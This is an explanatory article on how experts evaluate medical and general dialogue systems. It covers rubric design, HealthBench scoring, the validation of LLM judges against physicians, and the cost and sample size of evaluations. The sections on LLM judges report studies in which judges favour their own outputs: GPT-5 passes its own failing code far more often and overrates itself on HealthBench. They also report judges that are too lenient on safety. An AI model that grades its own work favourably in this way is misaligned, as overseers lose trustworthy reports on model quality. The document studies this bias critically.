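# Human expert evaluation of dialogue systems: cost, rater bias and the limits of rubrics written in advance

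## How experts rate a dialogue system

A dialogue system is software that converses with a person over one or more turns. Most dialogue systems today are chatbots built on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce plausible replies. Some systems do one job that anybody can check, such as reserving a table, so their developers can count successes. A chatbot that answers a worried parent is harder to score, because many different replies could be good and a fluent reply may still be dangerous. Developers and researchers therefore often ask people with professional knowledge of the subject to judge the conversations.

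Human evaluation of dialogue systems is older than LLMs. In *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues (2019) describe laboratory sessions in which volunteers talked to a system and then filled in a questionnaire, a field trial in which automated systems answered evening calls about Pittsburgh's buses, and later crowdsourcing, in which researchers pay people online to chat with a system and score it. Expert evaluation works in much the same way, but the raters are physicians, nurses or other professionals. They usually score conversations using a rubric, a written set of criteria with a scale or a number of points for each. In a preset rubric, the criteria are final before anyone has seen the conversations to be scored.

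The evaluation architect, the person or team that writes the rubric, usually also chooses the test conversations, the criteria, the raters, the scale and the way of combining scores. These choices settle most of what the result can show before any rating begins. The rater decides only whether a given reply is good enough on a given criterion.

### From scenarios to a final score

*Four general‐purpose large language models* compares chatbots' answers to questions about knee replacement. The researchers put 20 questions to each of four systems (ChatGPT-5, Claude 4, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5) and collected 80 replies. After the researchers had agreed on the criteria and the scoring method, three knee surgeons independently rated every reply without knowing which system had written it. Each surgeon scored each reply from 1 (extremely bad) to 5 (extremely good) on 13 qualities, such as accuracy,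 clarity and harm, which produced 3,120 scores in total. The researchers averaged the three surgeons' scores for each quality and then averaged the 13 results into a final score.

Averaging the marks is a judgement about how much each criterion matters. Harm counts for one thirteenth of the total, so a reply with the worst possible mark for harm and full marks for everything else would still get 4.7 out of 5. The architect set that weight by choosing to average, and the surgeons' marks cannot change it.

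The 13 qualities come from QUEST, a framework that *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* derives from a review of 142 studies. Under QUEST, a team first writes down what the system is for, whom it affects and what would count as success. It then decides how many replies to rate, what checklist to use, and how many raters it needs and with what background. QUEST recommends at least 130 replies for clinical decision support and generally six raters for clinical applications. The figure of 130 is rather weakly supported, because it is based on the 75th percentile of sample sizes in earlier studies and nobody calculated how many replies it takes to tell two systems apart.

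The choice of scenarios matters as much as their number. For ClinConsensus, a Chinese medical benchmark (a fixed set of test cases with a scoring method), physicians wrote 2,500 cases from their own practice. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team had experts grade three existing models' answers to the candidate cases and discarded those on which the models scored above 50%. This is a sensible way to keep a test difficult, but it means that a score of 40% on the remaining cases doesn't show how well a chatbot would do with ordinary patients.

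*Data Set and Benchmark (MedGPTEval) to Evaluate Responses From Large Language Models* describes five licensed clinicians who all received the same training in the process and criteria, to reduce the effect of differences in their clinical habits. Good training material defines each point on the scale, because "3 out of 5 for accuracy" means little without a description of a 3. Evaluation designers also try to hide which system wrote a reply, which requires removing more than its name. *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility* reports cutting the stock phrases with which particular models open and close their answers, as well as the reference lists. This stopped raters from recognising a model by its style, but without the references they could not judge its sources.

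A team must also decide which experts rate which replies. *MATRI* (2026), a maternal health assistant, had about 31% of its replies rated by all three of its medical experts, 42% by two and 27% by only one. Overlapping ratings let a team check whether its raters agree, while single ratings let the experts cover more replies, which matters because their time is scarce and is the main expense. Under QUEST, if agreement falls below a set level, a panel revises the guidelines, retrains the raters and has them score again until they reach it. The team then computes a mean or median for each quality and compares the systems.

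### Four choices in the design

Finch and Choi (2020), in *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, distinguish static from interactive evaluation. In static evaluation, researchers typically take an existing conversation between two people, have the system write the next reply, and show raters the result. In interactive evaluation, the rater talks to the system and then scores it. A rater who sees only one of the system's replies can't notice contradictions between replies, such as a chatbot recommending rest in its second reply and a long run in its sixth. Of the 20 papers Finch and Choi surveyed, 16 used static evaluation and two used interactive evaluation.

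A middle way is for experts to rate transcripts of conversations that other people led. In *CPM-MultiAgent* (2026), a project on simulating patients' emotions, students led 39 complete conversations, and three or four nursing experts who had taken no part in them rated each transcript. The experts could follow a conversation as it developed but could not test a suspicion by asking another question. However, several people can rate the same transcript and a later team can reuse it, whereas two raters who each hold their own conversation are not rating quite the same thing.

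A rater can score a single system, for example giving it a 4 for helpfulness (pointwise rating), or compare two systems and pick one (pairwise rating). A strict rater may give a reply a 3 and a lenient rater may give it a 5, even if both prefer it to the other system's reply. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared five such methods, using crowdworkers who either chatted with a system for six turns each or read pairs of finished conversations. One question was "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?"

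No method was best in every case. Choosing between two replies at every turn worked well when one system's replies clearly fitted the conversation better, for example because the systems were trained on different data. Comparing two whole conversations was better at detecting patterns that emerge slowly, such as a tendency to write long answers. Pointwise scoring worked well when two systems were alike except for a small difference in quality. The raters were not experts and the systems were those of 2022, so these results may not apply to physicians rating a modern chatbot. Pairwise rating, whoever does it, also doesn't establish whether either reply is safe.

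Experts can rate a reply on a scale or against a list of criteria that it either meets or does not meet. Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, had panels of physicians rate answers to 507 Kenyan clinical scenarios from 1 to 5 in each of 11 areas, including safety and communication. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, call yes-or-no criteria atomic because the rater decides only whether a reply meets each one, not how well. Rubric writers for *PanCanBench* (2026), a set of questions about pancreatic cancer, were instructed to avoid partial credit where possible and to try each criterion on several machine-written replies to see whether its wording was clear.

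Graded scoring and met-or-not-met scoring differ in how they treat criteria that a reply only partly meets. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) describes a reply that fully met one of seven equally weighted criteria, partly met three and omitted three. With half credit for the partly met criteria, the reply scored 35.7 out of 100. If raters could only mark each criterion as met or not met, a strict rater would have given the same reply 14.3 and a generous rater 57.1. Some studies use both formats. *Promising performance of locally deployed large language models* rescaled five-point scores to a range from 0 to 1 to match its yes-or-no items, and reversed the scoring of items on which "yes" was an unfavourable answer.

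**General and conversation-specific criteria.** The Kenyan panels used the same 11 areas for every scenario. A question like "Is the advice safe?" fits any medical conversation, but the rater has to work out what counts as safe in each one. A criterion written for a single conversation can name the drug and the dose. Zheng and colleagues used both kinds, with exactly 30 yes-or-no criteria per case, and about 42% of all the criteria appear in only one case. Across 11 models, replies met the generic criteria on communication, disclaimers and safety compliance 60.2% of the time, and the case-specific clinical criteria 38.8% of the time. A purely general rubric might well have given all 11 models higher scores. However, general criteria don't have to be rewritten for each new conversation. For that reason, *Health-SCORE* (2026) grouped similar conversation-specific criteria by computer, had domain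 experts correct the groups, and condensed them into 29 reusable criteria.

### HealthBench as a worked case

The criteria that went into Health-SCORE came from HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in May 2025 and which has become a common reference point for medical chatbots. *Dissecting HealthBench* (Liu and Liu, 2025) reports that 262 physicians with experience across 60 countries developed 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. The conversations are mostly synthetic and mostly short, and 85% are in English. Each ends with a user message, and the system under test writes only the next reply. In Finch and Choi's terms, this is static evaluation, even when the conversation has several turns.

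The median conversation has 11 criteria. Each carries between −10 and +10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, quote one worth +7 for saying that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and one worth −8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin (a blood thinner) after a missed one. The score of a reply is the sum of the points for every criterion it meets, divided by the sum of the positive points alone:

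$$s_i = \frac{\sum_j z_{ij}\,w_{ij}}{\sum_j \max(0,\,w_{ij})}$$

Here *w* is the number of points for criterion *j* in conversation *i*, and *z* is 1 if the reply meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. In an invented example, a user writes that they took their blood pressure tablet twice this morning and now feel dizzy. The chatbot tells them to ring a doctor now, to lie down and not to drive, and to stop taking the tablets for the rest of the month.

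| Criterion | Points | Met? | Counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to contact a doctor or poison line now | +8 | yes | +8 |
| Asks which medicine it was and what dose | +6 | no | 0 |
| Advises sitting or lying down and not driving | +4 | yes | +4 |
| Advises stopping the medicine without asking a doctor | −6 | yes | −6 |

The numerator is 6 and the denominator is 8 + 6 + 4 = 18, so the reply scores 0.33. Without the bad advice it would have scored 0.67. A reply with only the bad advice would score −0.33.

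Accounts differ on what happens to a negative score. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), which aims to follow the official protocol, lets individual conversations score below zero, averages them all with equal weight, and then clips the average to between 0 and 1. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes the same order for a sister benchmark, HealthBench Professional. But Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, raise every negative reply score to zero before averaging.

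An example from Ravichandran and colleagues shows the effect. A clinician describes a haemophilia patient whose blood pressure is falling. The reply earns 7 points for mentioning fluids but never tells the clinician to summon emergency help, so it misses a +10 criterion and triggers a −10 one. With 25 positive points available, it scores −0.12 under the first rule and 0 under the second, which raises negative scores to zero. That adjustment can raise an average but never lower it. Ravichandran and colleagues were comparing their company's product with published scores for other systems. If they scored it by their stated rule and the others followed the official one, part of the product's lead comes from the difference in rules.

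Under both rules, a reply's strengths can offset its weaknesses. *InclusionMed* describes a stricter rule in PhysicianBench, which passes a reply only if it clears every checkpoint in the case. Zheng and colleagues use an intermediate rule that gives no credit unless a reply meets at least 10 of its 30 criteria. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 met 52.1% of the criteria on average, but scored 32.9 out of 100 with the threshold applied.

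Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, but OpenAI's GPT-4.1 does the routine grading, so a system can get a score without a physician reading its replies. The model judges whether a reply meets each criterion, one criterion at a time. In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues put 3,611 HealthBench questions to Google and used GPT-4.1 to grade the AI-written summaries above the search results, a total of 41,180 pairs of summary and criterion. None of their own coders had clinical training. They relied on GPT-4.1 after confirming, on a sample of physicians' gradings, that it agreed with physicians slightly more closely than physicians agreed with one another.

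### Raters can agree and be wrong

Reliability is the degree to which repeated ratings of the same conversation give the same result. Validity is the degree to which a score reflects the quality it is meant to measure. Deriu and colleagues treat the two as separate requirements for a good automatic evaluation method, which should be "repeatable" and should correlate with human judgement. Correlation with human judgement can't be used to check the human judges themselves.

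Suppose a regulator halves the safe daily dose of a painkiller, and three raters don't know about the change. A chatbot recommends the old dose in 50 conversations. All three raters mark "gives a safe dose" as met every time, and would do so again next week. Their reliability is perfect, but all 150 marks are wrong. QUEST's loop of revising and retraining would not help, because it stops when raters agree, and these raters agreed from the start.

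The rubric may also be at fault, even when raters apply it correctly. To set their threshold, Zheng and colleagues had physicians write their own answers to 285 of the cases, and an independent group of physicians scored them. The answers met an average of 10.19 of the 30 criteria, or 34%, well below GPT-5.2's 52.1%. The comparison is rough because GPT-5.2 was graded by a model and on the full set of cases. The chatbot may be more thorough than a physician, or the rubric may reward spelling out points that physicians often leave unstated because a colleague would understand them. We couldn't determine which explanation is right by getting graders to agree more closely. Zheng and colleagues cautiously treat the physicians' score as a measure of what the physicians made explicit, not as a standard of safe care.

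## Why expert judgement is the reference for other measures

Researchers check almost every cheaper way of scoring a dialogue system against human ratings, preferably those of experts, even though experts can agree and still be wrong. The usual argument is that nobody can list all the good replies to a message beforehand, so somebody has to read each reply in context and decide whether it is good. Unlike a multiple-choice question, a message to a chatbot has many good replies, some with hardly a word in common. Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022) call this the "one-to-many" nature of dialogue in *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog*.

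### Why counting shared words failed

Dialogue researchers tried to evaluate replies without human readers, using metrics from machine translation. The best known, BLEU, measures how many words and short runs of words a reply shares with a reference reply written by a person. Its common form multiplies together the results for runs of one to four words, so a reply that shares no four-word run with the reference can score zero.

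*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which one friend suggests seeing a movie. The reference reply declines and proposes something active. A system's reply, which accepts and mentions that the film about Turing is out, is sensible but has a BLEU score of 0.

Liu and colleagues compared automatic metrics with ratings from 25 volunteers in their computer science department. The volunteers saw 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a technical support forum for Ubuntu, an operating system, and rated five replies to each from 1 to 5. One reply came from a person, three came from dialogue systems, and one was picked at random from elsewhere in the data. On Twitter, the best metric was a version of BLEU that compares only single words and pairs of words. Its correlation with the volunteers' ratings was 0.36, where 1 means the same ranking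 and 0 means no relation. On the Ubuntu conversations its correlation was 0.04, and no metric did significantly better than chance. When Liu and colleagues split the volunteers into two random groups, the groups' ratings correlated at about 0.95.

The figure of 0.95 overstates how well individual volunteers agreed. It comes from comparing the averages of two groups, which hides differences between individuals, and Liu and colleagues had already excluded two people who agreed poorly with the rest. Between individuals, the median Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) was about 0.55. Even so, word-matching was clearly far worse than asking people. The volunteers were not experts, so the case for experts also depends on assuming that a lay reader can't tell whether a fluent answer about warfarin is correct.

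Later metrics used neural networks instead of counting shared words, and many needed no reference reply. Mehri and colleagues describe ADEM (2017), an early network that predicts a reply's quality, and FED (2020), which needs no reference and estimates how likely certain follow-up remarks would be after the reply. The newer metrics correlated moderately with human ratings, but their performance depended heavily on the dataset, and many struggled with long conversations.

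Each of these metrics was judged by how well it matched human ratings, and those ratings were sometimes a weak standard. *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* (Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry in a competition to predict people's scores for whole conversations. Only one person had annotated each conversation. Most of the training scores for relevance fell between 6 and 10 on a scale that supposedly ran to 100, while the test scores ran from 1 to 10. The organisers also ranked entries by absolute correlation, so a metric that ranked the conversations in exactly the reverse order would have received a perfect score. The team's prompted language models came second with "only modest correlations", and it is hard to say how much of the shortfall was due to the models.

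Even a large set of human labels can't show how often annotators agree unless some items are labelled more than once. In *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents*, Kumar M, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) at the retailer Lowe's validated an automatic evaluator of the company's chatbots against 12,980 records labelled by four trained annotators. Each record had only one label, so we can't tell how often the annotators would have agreed, or how closely the evaluator could have matched their labels at best.

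### What "most reliable" means

Mehri and colleagues call human evaluation "generally the most reliable approach", but add that it may be inconsistent. Different annotators' ratings of the same utterance often differ significantly, and one annotator's scores may vary with their mood. Elizabeth and colleagues make the same points about reliability and inconsistency.

Mehri and colleagues call human evaluation "most reliable", but they also say that automatic metrics are more consistent and more reproducible than people. These claims contradict each other if reliability means repeatability. They seem to use "most reliable" to mean that human ratings come closest to what we want to know, which is a claim about validity.

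The case for using expert judgement as the reference is stronger for some qualities than for others. Whether a reply is clear or kind depends mostly on how people react to it, so a metric that contradicted nearly every reader would be wrong. The safety of a dose, however, doesn't depend on what raters think. Experts usually know the answer, but a clinical trial or an updated guideline can show that they don't. For medical accuracy, then, expert judgement has less authority than an answer key, and it is the reference mostly because it is the best source available for an arbitrary new reply.

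### How closely LLM judges match physicians

LLM judges, language models prompted to score conversations in place of a human rater, have replaced most of the older metrics. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) recounts early evidence that strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time in general chat. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) notes that in specialised fields, researchers generally validate a judge against raters with experience of the field.

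HealthBench has the best-known validation of a model's grading against expert judgement. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts of "met" or "not met" on 34 criteria, usually with two physicians per case. It also reports that, in the original results, GPT-4.1 achieved a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' verdicts.

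F1 combines two proportions. Precision (*P*) is the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that the physicians confirm, and recall (*R*) is the share of the physicians' "met" verdicts that the grader finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Macro F1 averages the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met", so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one. The physicians marked 77% of cases as met, so a grader that marked every case as met would agree with them 77% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.44.

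Borgohain and Mariathas also report that agreement between GPT-4.1 and physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, and that agreement between physicians covered the same range. These percentages probably don't measure simple agreement, because the physicians were unanimous in 77.5% of cases, which is above the top of the range. Whatever the measure, GPT-4.1 agreed with a physician about as well as another physician did.

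This is a real achievement, but it doesn't make the two interchangeable. If one physician is a little strict about one case and another about the next, their differences partly cancel out over 5,000 conversations. A single judge that favours long replies, for example, would favour them in all 5,000. The physicians and the single judge could therefore have the same rate of agreement on individual cases and still rank chatbots differently.

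Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) report the other widely quoted result in *MedHELM*, a collection of 35 medical benchmarks. They used a jury of three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B), each of which scored an output from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity. The jury's score is the average of the nine marks. To validate this score, they had 20 clinicians rate 56 outputs on the same three qualities, with at least two clinicians per output.

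Bedi and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is 1 when raters' scores move together perfectly and near 0 when they are unrelated. They also tested ROUGE-L and BERTScore, two older metrics that compare an output with a reference text. ROUGE-L measures the word sequences they share, and BERTScore measures how close their words are in meaning.

| Outputs | LLM jury | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | Clinicians with one another |
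|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 0.474 | 0.441 | 0.361 | 0.426 |
| 31 clinical notes | 0.305 | 0.250 | 0.445 | 0.458 |
| 25 answers to patients' questions | 0.625 | 0.668 | 0.343 | 0.520 |

Bedi and colleagues conclude that the jury surpassed the agreement between clinicians and is a valid stand-in for them. In the top row, the jury scored 0.47 and the clinicians 0.43. But BERTScore also scored higher than the clinicians, at 0.44, and few people would accept it as a substitute for a doctor. The 95% confidence interval for the jury runs from 0.10 to 0.69, so the data are compatible with a jury much worse or much better than the clinicians. On clinical notes, the jury scored lower than the clinicians. The row closest to dialogue, answers to patients' questions, is based on 25 outputs.

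The comparison also favours the jury, because Bedi and colleagues compared its scores with the clinicians' average but compared the clinicians with one another in pairs. An average contains less noise than one person's score, so it is easier to match. If any two clinicians' scores correlate at 0.50 and differ only through independent random error, an equally reliable third clinician will correlate at 0.58 with their average. A gap of 0.05 in the jury's favour could easily come from averaging alone.

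The evidence for replacing experts with models is stronger when the question is narrow. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), a jury of ten models decided whether particular facts were present in clinical summaries. The jury's agreement with the majority vote of seven physicians, measured by kappa, was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. The intervals overlap, but the jury passed the study's planned test of being no worse than one expert. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), adding an LLM judge to the group of clinicians lowered the group's agreement by only 0.01.

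### Where judges and experts part company

Several studies from 2026 are less encouraging. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) tested whether judges could identify incomplete replies from medical chatbots. It measured AUC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete reply above a randomly chosen incomplete one. The judges' AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where random scoring would give 0.5. To catch 90% of the incomplete replies, clinicians would still have had to read over 90% of all replies, so the judges would have saved them almost no work. More detailed rubrics made little difference.

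The judges' reasons also differed from the clinicians'. Even when a judge and a clinician both called a reply incomplete, they named the same main omission only 24.6% of the time, and in 30.2% of cases their concerns were entirely different. An agreement rate would count all of these cases as agreement. Developers who use the judge's comments to improve the chatbot might therefore add things that no clinician had missed.

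The contrast with *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* probably comes from the task. Checking whether a summary contains a named fact mostly takes reading, but to notice that a reply should have asked about pregnancy, the judge has to think of pregnancy unprompted.

LLM judges can also be too lenient about safety. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested whether models avoid firm conclusions when they lack the facts to support them. The LLM judges gave credit for appropriate uncertainty more often than clinicians did. GPT-5.5 ranked second when it judged itself and nearly last when models from other companies judged it. Pooling four judges made the scores more repeatable, but when two votes out of four were enough for a pass, the panel agreed with the stricter clinician no better than the worst single judge did. Requiring a unanimous vote roughly halved the wrongly lenient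 verdicts. The judges would have looked less lenient if a more relaxed clinician had been the standard.

Overall preferences between systems seem to be even harder for LLM judges to reproduce. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), specialists and LLM judges made the same blinded comparisons of answers to real clinical questions. They generally agreed about which tool was best but not about the order of the others. The average correlation with the specialists was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.067 for a jury of models. Using a jury therefore doesn't reliably improve agreement with experts, however well it does on simpler questions.

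In some fields LLM judges disagree with one another about the same reply, so they can't all match the experts. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found judges fairly dependable at recognising overtly harmful content such as violence, but unreliable at spotting problems with advice in regulated fields such as finance. *aipsy-judge* (2026) reports that none of three leading models was reliable for grading the safety of mental-health conversations, though the paper also presents a specialised judge, and poor results for general-purpose models help the case for it.

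### Matching people and being right

All of these studies treat the human verdict as correct, which makes the validation circular. When an LLM judge and the raters disagree, their level of agreement doesn't show which side is wrong. In the earlier example of the painkiller whose safe dose a regulator had halved, three raters wrongly approved 50 conversations. An LLM judge that knew about the change would have rejected all 50. A validation study would record no agreement on those conversations and might well discard the judge in favour of one that was as out of date as the raters.

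Checking expert ratings independently requires a fact that doesn't depend on the raters, such as a court decision. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators scored how comprehensively models reasoned about cases at the European Court of Human Rights, and the researchers knew how the court had ruled. Across 60 answers, the comprehensiveness scores had almost no correlation (0.08) with whether the model had predicted the ruling correctly. The annotators weren't necessarily wrong, because a thorough answer can still be mistaken, but a high score was little indication of a correct prediction.

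The same study also shows that human ratings can be an unreliable reference. Its three LLM judges agreed with one another at 0.41 (Krippendorff's alpha, another measure corrected for chance), while the human annotators agreed at only 0.09. Each judge correlated weakly with the annotators' average (0.16 to 0.33), and the paper concludes that the judges follow a shared model pattern rather than human judgement. That may be so, but an average of three people who agree at 0.09 is mostly noise. By the standard formula for the reliability of an average, even a perfect judge would correlate with it at only about 0.48, so the weak correlations reflect the annotators' disagreement almost as much as the judges' shortcomings.

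Computer programs offer a cleaner test, because a program either passes a given check or fails it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, turned 5,685 such checks into yes-or-no criteria and asked models to judge whether code would meet them. GPT-5's verdicts were right 97% of the time. But when code failed a check, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass it wrongly if GPT-5 had written it as if an unrelated model had. A judge can therefore be accurate overall and still be severely biased in the few cases it gets wrong.

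Pombal and colleagues then examined HealthBench, which has no such checks, so they used the majority vote of five judges as the reference. Self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4. But five of the 12 judges were, if anything, harder on their own replies. The reference was itself a panel of models, which may share errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) points out that a GPT-based judge may approve an error in a GPT-based chatbot's reply because neither model can recognise it. Physicians are a useful reference partly because they are likely to make different mistakes from the chatbot.

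### What remains for experts

The agreement figures could mean that models can now replace people as graders. If physicians agree with GPT-4.1 as well as they agree with one another, a physician's verdict on one more criterion adds little. Experts would still have to write the criteria and choose the cases, because HealthBench's grader only applies criteria that physicians wrote. They would also have to rate a new sample whenever the judge, the subject or the kind of chatbot changed. Bedi and colleagues validated their jury on two of the 13 benchmarks that needed one, and acknowledge that more clinician ratings would strengthen the case for it.

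A more cautious reading is that a match shows only that a model can reproduce average human scores under human-written criteria. The average may be a poor guide when one physician in five has noticed a dangerous interaction and the others haven't. A model that perfectly reproduced the majority's verdict would miss the danger too. On this reading, experts must also keep reading replies themselves, especially where safety is at stake, and record the reasons for their scores.

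The evidence supports replacing experts for narrow, explicit criteria, such as whether a reply mentions a named fact, but not for open questions about whether a reply is complete or safe, where recent results are poor. Mehri and colleagues had already argued that automatic metrics should supplement human evaluation, and they describe a system that requests a human rating when confidence in its own rating is low. This uses experts efficiently if the low-confidence ratings are the ones most likely to be wrong. But in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, the stricter clinician disagreed with about one in four of the verdicts on which all the LLM judges agreed, and experts who reviewed only the disputed cases would not have seen those verdicts.

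## What expert evaluation costs

Sending experts only the disputed cases is tempting because their time is expensive. Most of the cost of an expert evaluation comes from multiplying four numbers:

$$C = N \times R \times T \times w + F$$

*N* is the number of conversations, *R* the number of raters who score each one, *T* the hours one rating takes, and *w* the hourly pay. *F* is the cost of writing the rubric, training and calibrating the raters, and settling their disagreements. Suppose three clinicians each rate the same 200 conversations, spending 20 minutes on each conversation at $100 an hour. The ratings would take 200 hours and cost $20,000, not including *F*.

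### Pay and rating time

Experts' pay varies widely. In *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026), three psychology postgraduates received 35 yuan an hour (about $5 at seven yuan to the dollar), roughly double the local wage for research assistants. Clinicians who rated chatbot replies for *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) received $65 for a session with a median length of 22 minutes, which is about $177 an hour, or less if they spent extra time on instructions. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) values clinicians' time at $100 an hour, and *Metric Match* (2026) cites a figure of up to $500 an hour for oncologists.

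Of the six annotators in *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025), four were unpaid (two doctoral-level researchers and two licensed counsellors), and the other two earned about 20 yuan an hour. A budget based on such a study will be too low for anyone who can't find volunteers.

Rating time depends mainly on how many judgements the rater makes. In *F-Actor* (2026), computer scientists took an average of 56 minutes to rate 60 dialogues for coherence and faithfulness to a given story, or just under a minute per dialogue. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) timed several methods on the same 400 conversations, which averaged about 30 turns. Its raters, experienced online annotators without special knowledge of the subject, earned an estimated $20 an hour.

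| Method | What the rater does | Median minutes | Estimated cost for 400 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-conversation rating | Scores the conversation from 1 to 5 on eight qualities | 2.8 | $374 |
| Comparison | Picks the better of two conversations on the same qualities | 4.4 per pair | $290 |
| Behaviour labels, final set | Marks which listed behaviours each reply shows | 15.2 | $2,023 |
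| Reply-by-reply rating | Scores every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities | 19.9 | $2,658 |
| Behaviour labels, all 16 | As above, with the full list | 25.6 | $3,414 |

The prices and chatbots are from 2022, but the ratios between methods are still informative. Scoring each reply took about seven times as long as scoring the whole conversation.

The cheaper methods also detected fewer differences between chatbots. Finch and colleagues compared four chatbots, which form six pairs, using the same number of conversations for each chatbot. Labeling self-contradictions distinguished five of the pairs. Rating consistency distinguished two, whether raters scored whole conversations or single replies, and comparisons distinguished one. A team using the cheapest method to study contradictions might therefore have to buy many more conversations. For overall quality, though, Finch and colleagues suggest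 that whole-conversation ratings may be the most cost-effective.

### The work around the ratings

Writing criteria can cost as much as applying them. For *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, which concerns clinical documentation, 20 clinicians spent 919 hours over five months producing 3,108 accepted rubrics, an average of 17.7 minutes each. At $100 an hour, their time cost about $92,000, or $29.50 per rubric. A language model wrote 823 rubrics for about $14, or 2 cents each, not including the time to check them.

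Training and calibration add to the raters' workload. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether chatbots do too much of a distressed user's thinking for them. Three experts wrote the scoring scheme, and seven graduate trainees scored a shared set of replies for practice, discussed their disagreements in a workshop and then scored the set again. The two practice rounds produced about 6,400 judgements, more than the 5,324 in the evaluation itself, though the two figures may not count the same kind of judgement.

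Calibration also has no fixed length when raters have to reach a target level of agreement. The three Chinese postgraduates practised on 50 dialogues until their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for several raters), reached 0.75. Their agreement fell to an average of 0.61 in the formal evaluation.

Teams may also pay to train people who never rate anything. Finch and colleagues wrote three training conversations for each labelling task and admitted only annotators who made few mistakes on the third. They tried students, workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace and a specialist annotation company. Too few students took part and too few Mechanical Turk workers passed the training, so after two weeks only the company's annotators had finished a trial of five conversations.

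### K-Bench's 51,146 answers

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), a large clinical benchmark, used six clinicians to rate 151 transcripts of chatbots talking to simulated patients. The conversations ran up to 20 turns and covered suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. At least three clinicians rated each transcript, and each clinician rated about 80 transcripts on average. Each rating required 107 answers, so the 478 ratings took 51,146 answers in total.

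The total of 107 questions per transcript somewhat overstates the number of decisions a clinician makes. Twenty questions appear once for each of the four risks, and the other 27 appear only once. If a clinician marks a risk as absent, the other 19 questions about it become "not applicable". A transcript with one risk therefore needs at most 4 + 19 + 27 = 50 considered answers, and only a transcript with all four risks needs 107.

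The 478 ratings would take 159 hours if each transcript took 20 minutes, or 319 hours if each took 40. These totals exclude the roughly fortnightly meetings of the ten-person panel that developed the benchmark, the five practice transcripts that every clinician rated, the individual feedback clinicians received, and the work of the two researchers who reviewed the ratings and settled disagreements.

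Those ratings calibrated an automated judge, GPT-4o, which then scored 125 chatbot configurations on 200 cases each. If three clinicians had each spent 20 minutes rating all 25,000 conversations individually, they would have needed 25,000 hours in total. Vowels and colleagues reasonably conclude that clinicians alone could not have sustained evaluation on that scale.

### How many conversations a comparison needs

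To find out whether one chatbot is better than another, a team collects *n* conversations with each. Each conversation gets one score, the average of its raters' marks, and the scores for one chatbot vary with standard deviation *s*. The average of *n* independent scores has a variance of *s*²/*n*. The difference between two such averages has twice that variance, so its standard error is

$$SE = s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

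Two equally good chatbots will still get slightly different averages by chance. At the usual 5% significance level, a team reports a difference only if it is larger than $z_a = 1.96$ standard errors. If the true difference *d* were exactly that large, the observed difference would fall short of the threshold about half the time. To detect it 80% of the time (80% power), *d* must be a further $z_b = 0.84$ standard errors above the threshold:

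$$d = (z_a + z_b)\,s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{2(z_a+z_b)^2 s^2}{d^2}$$

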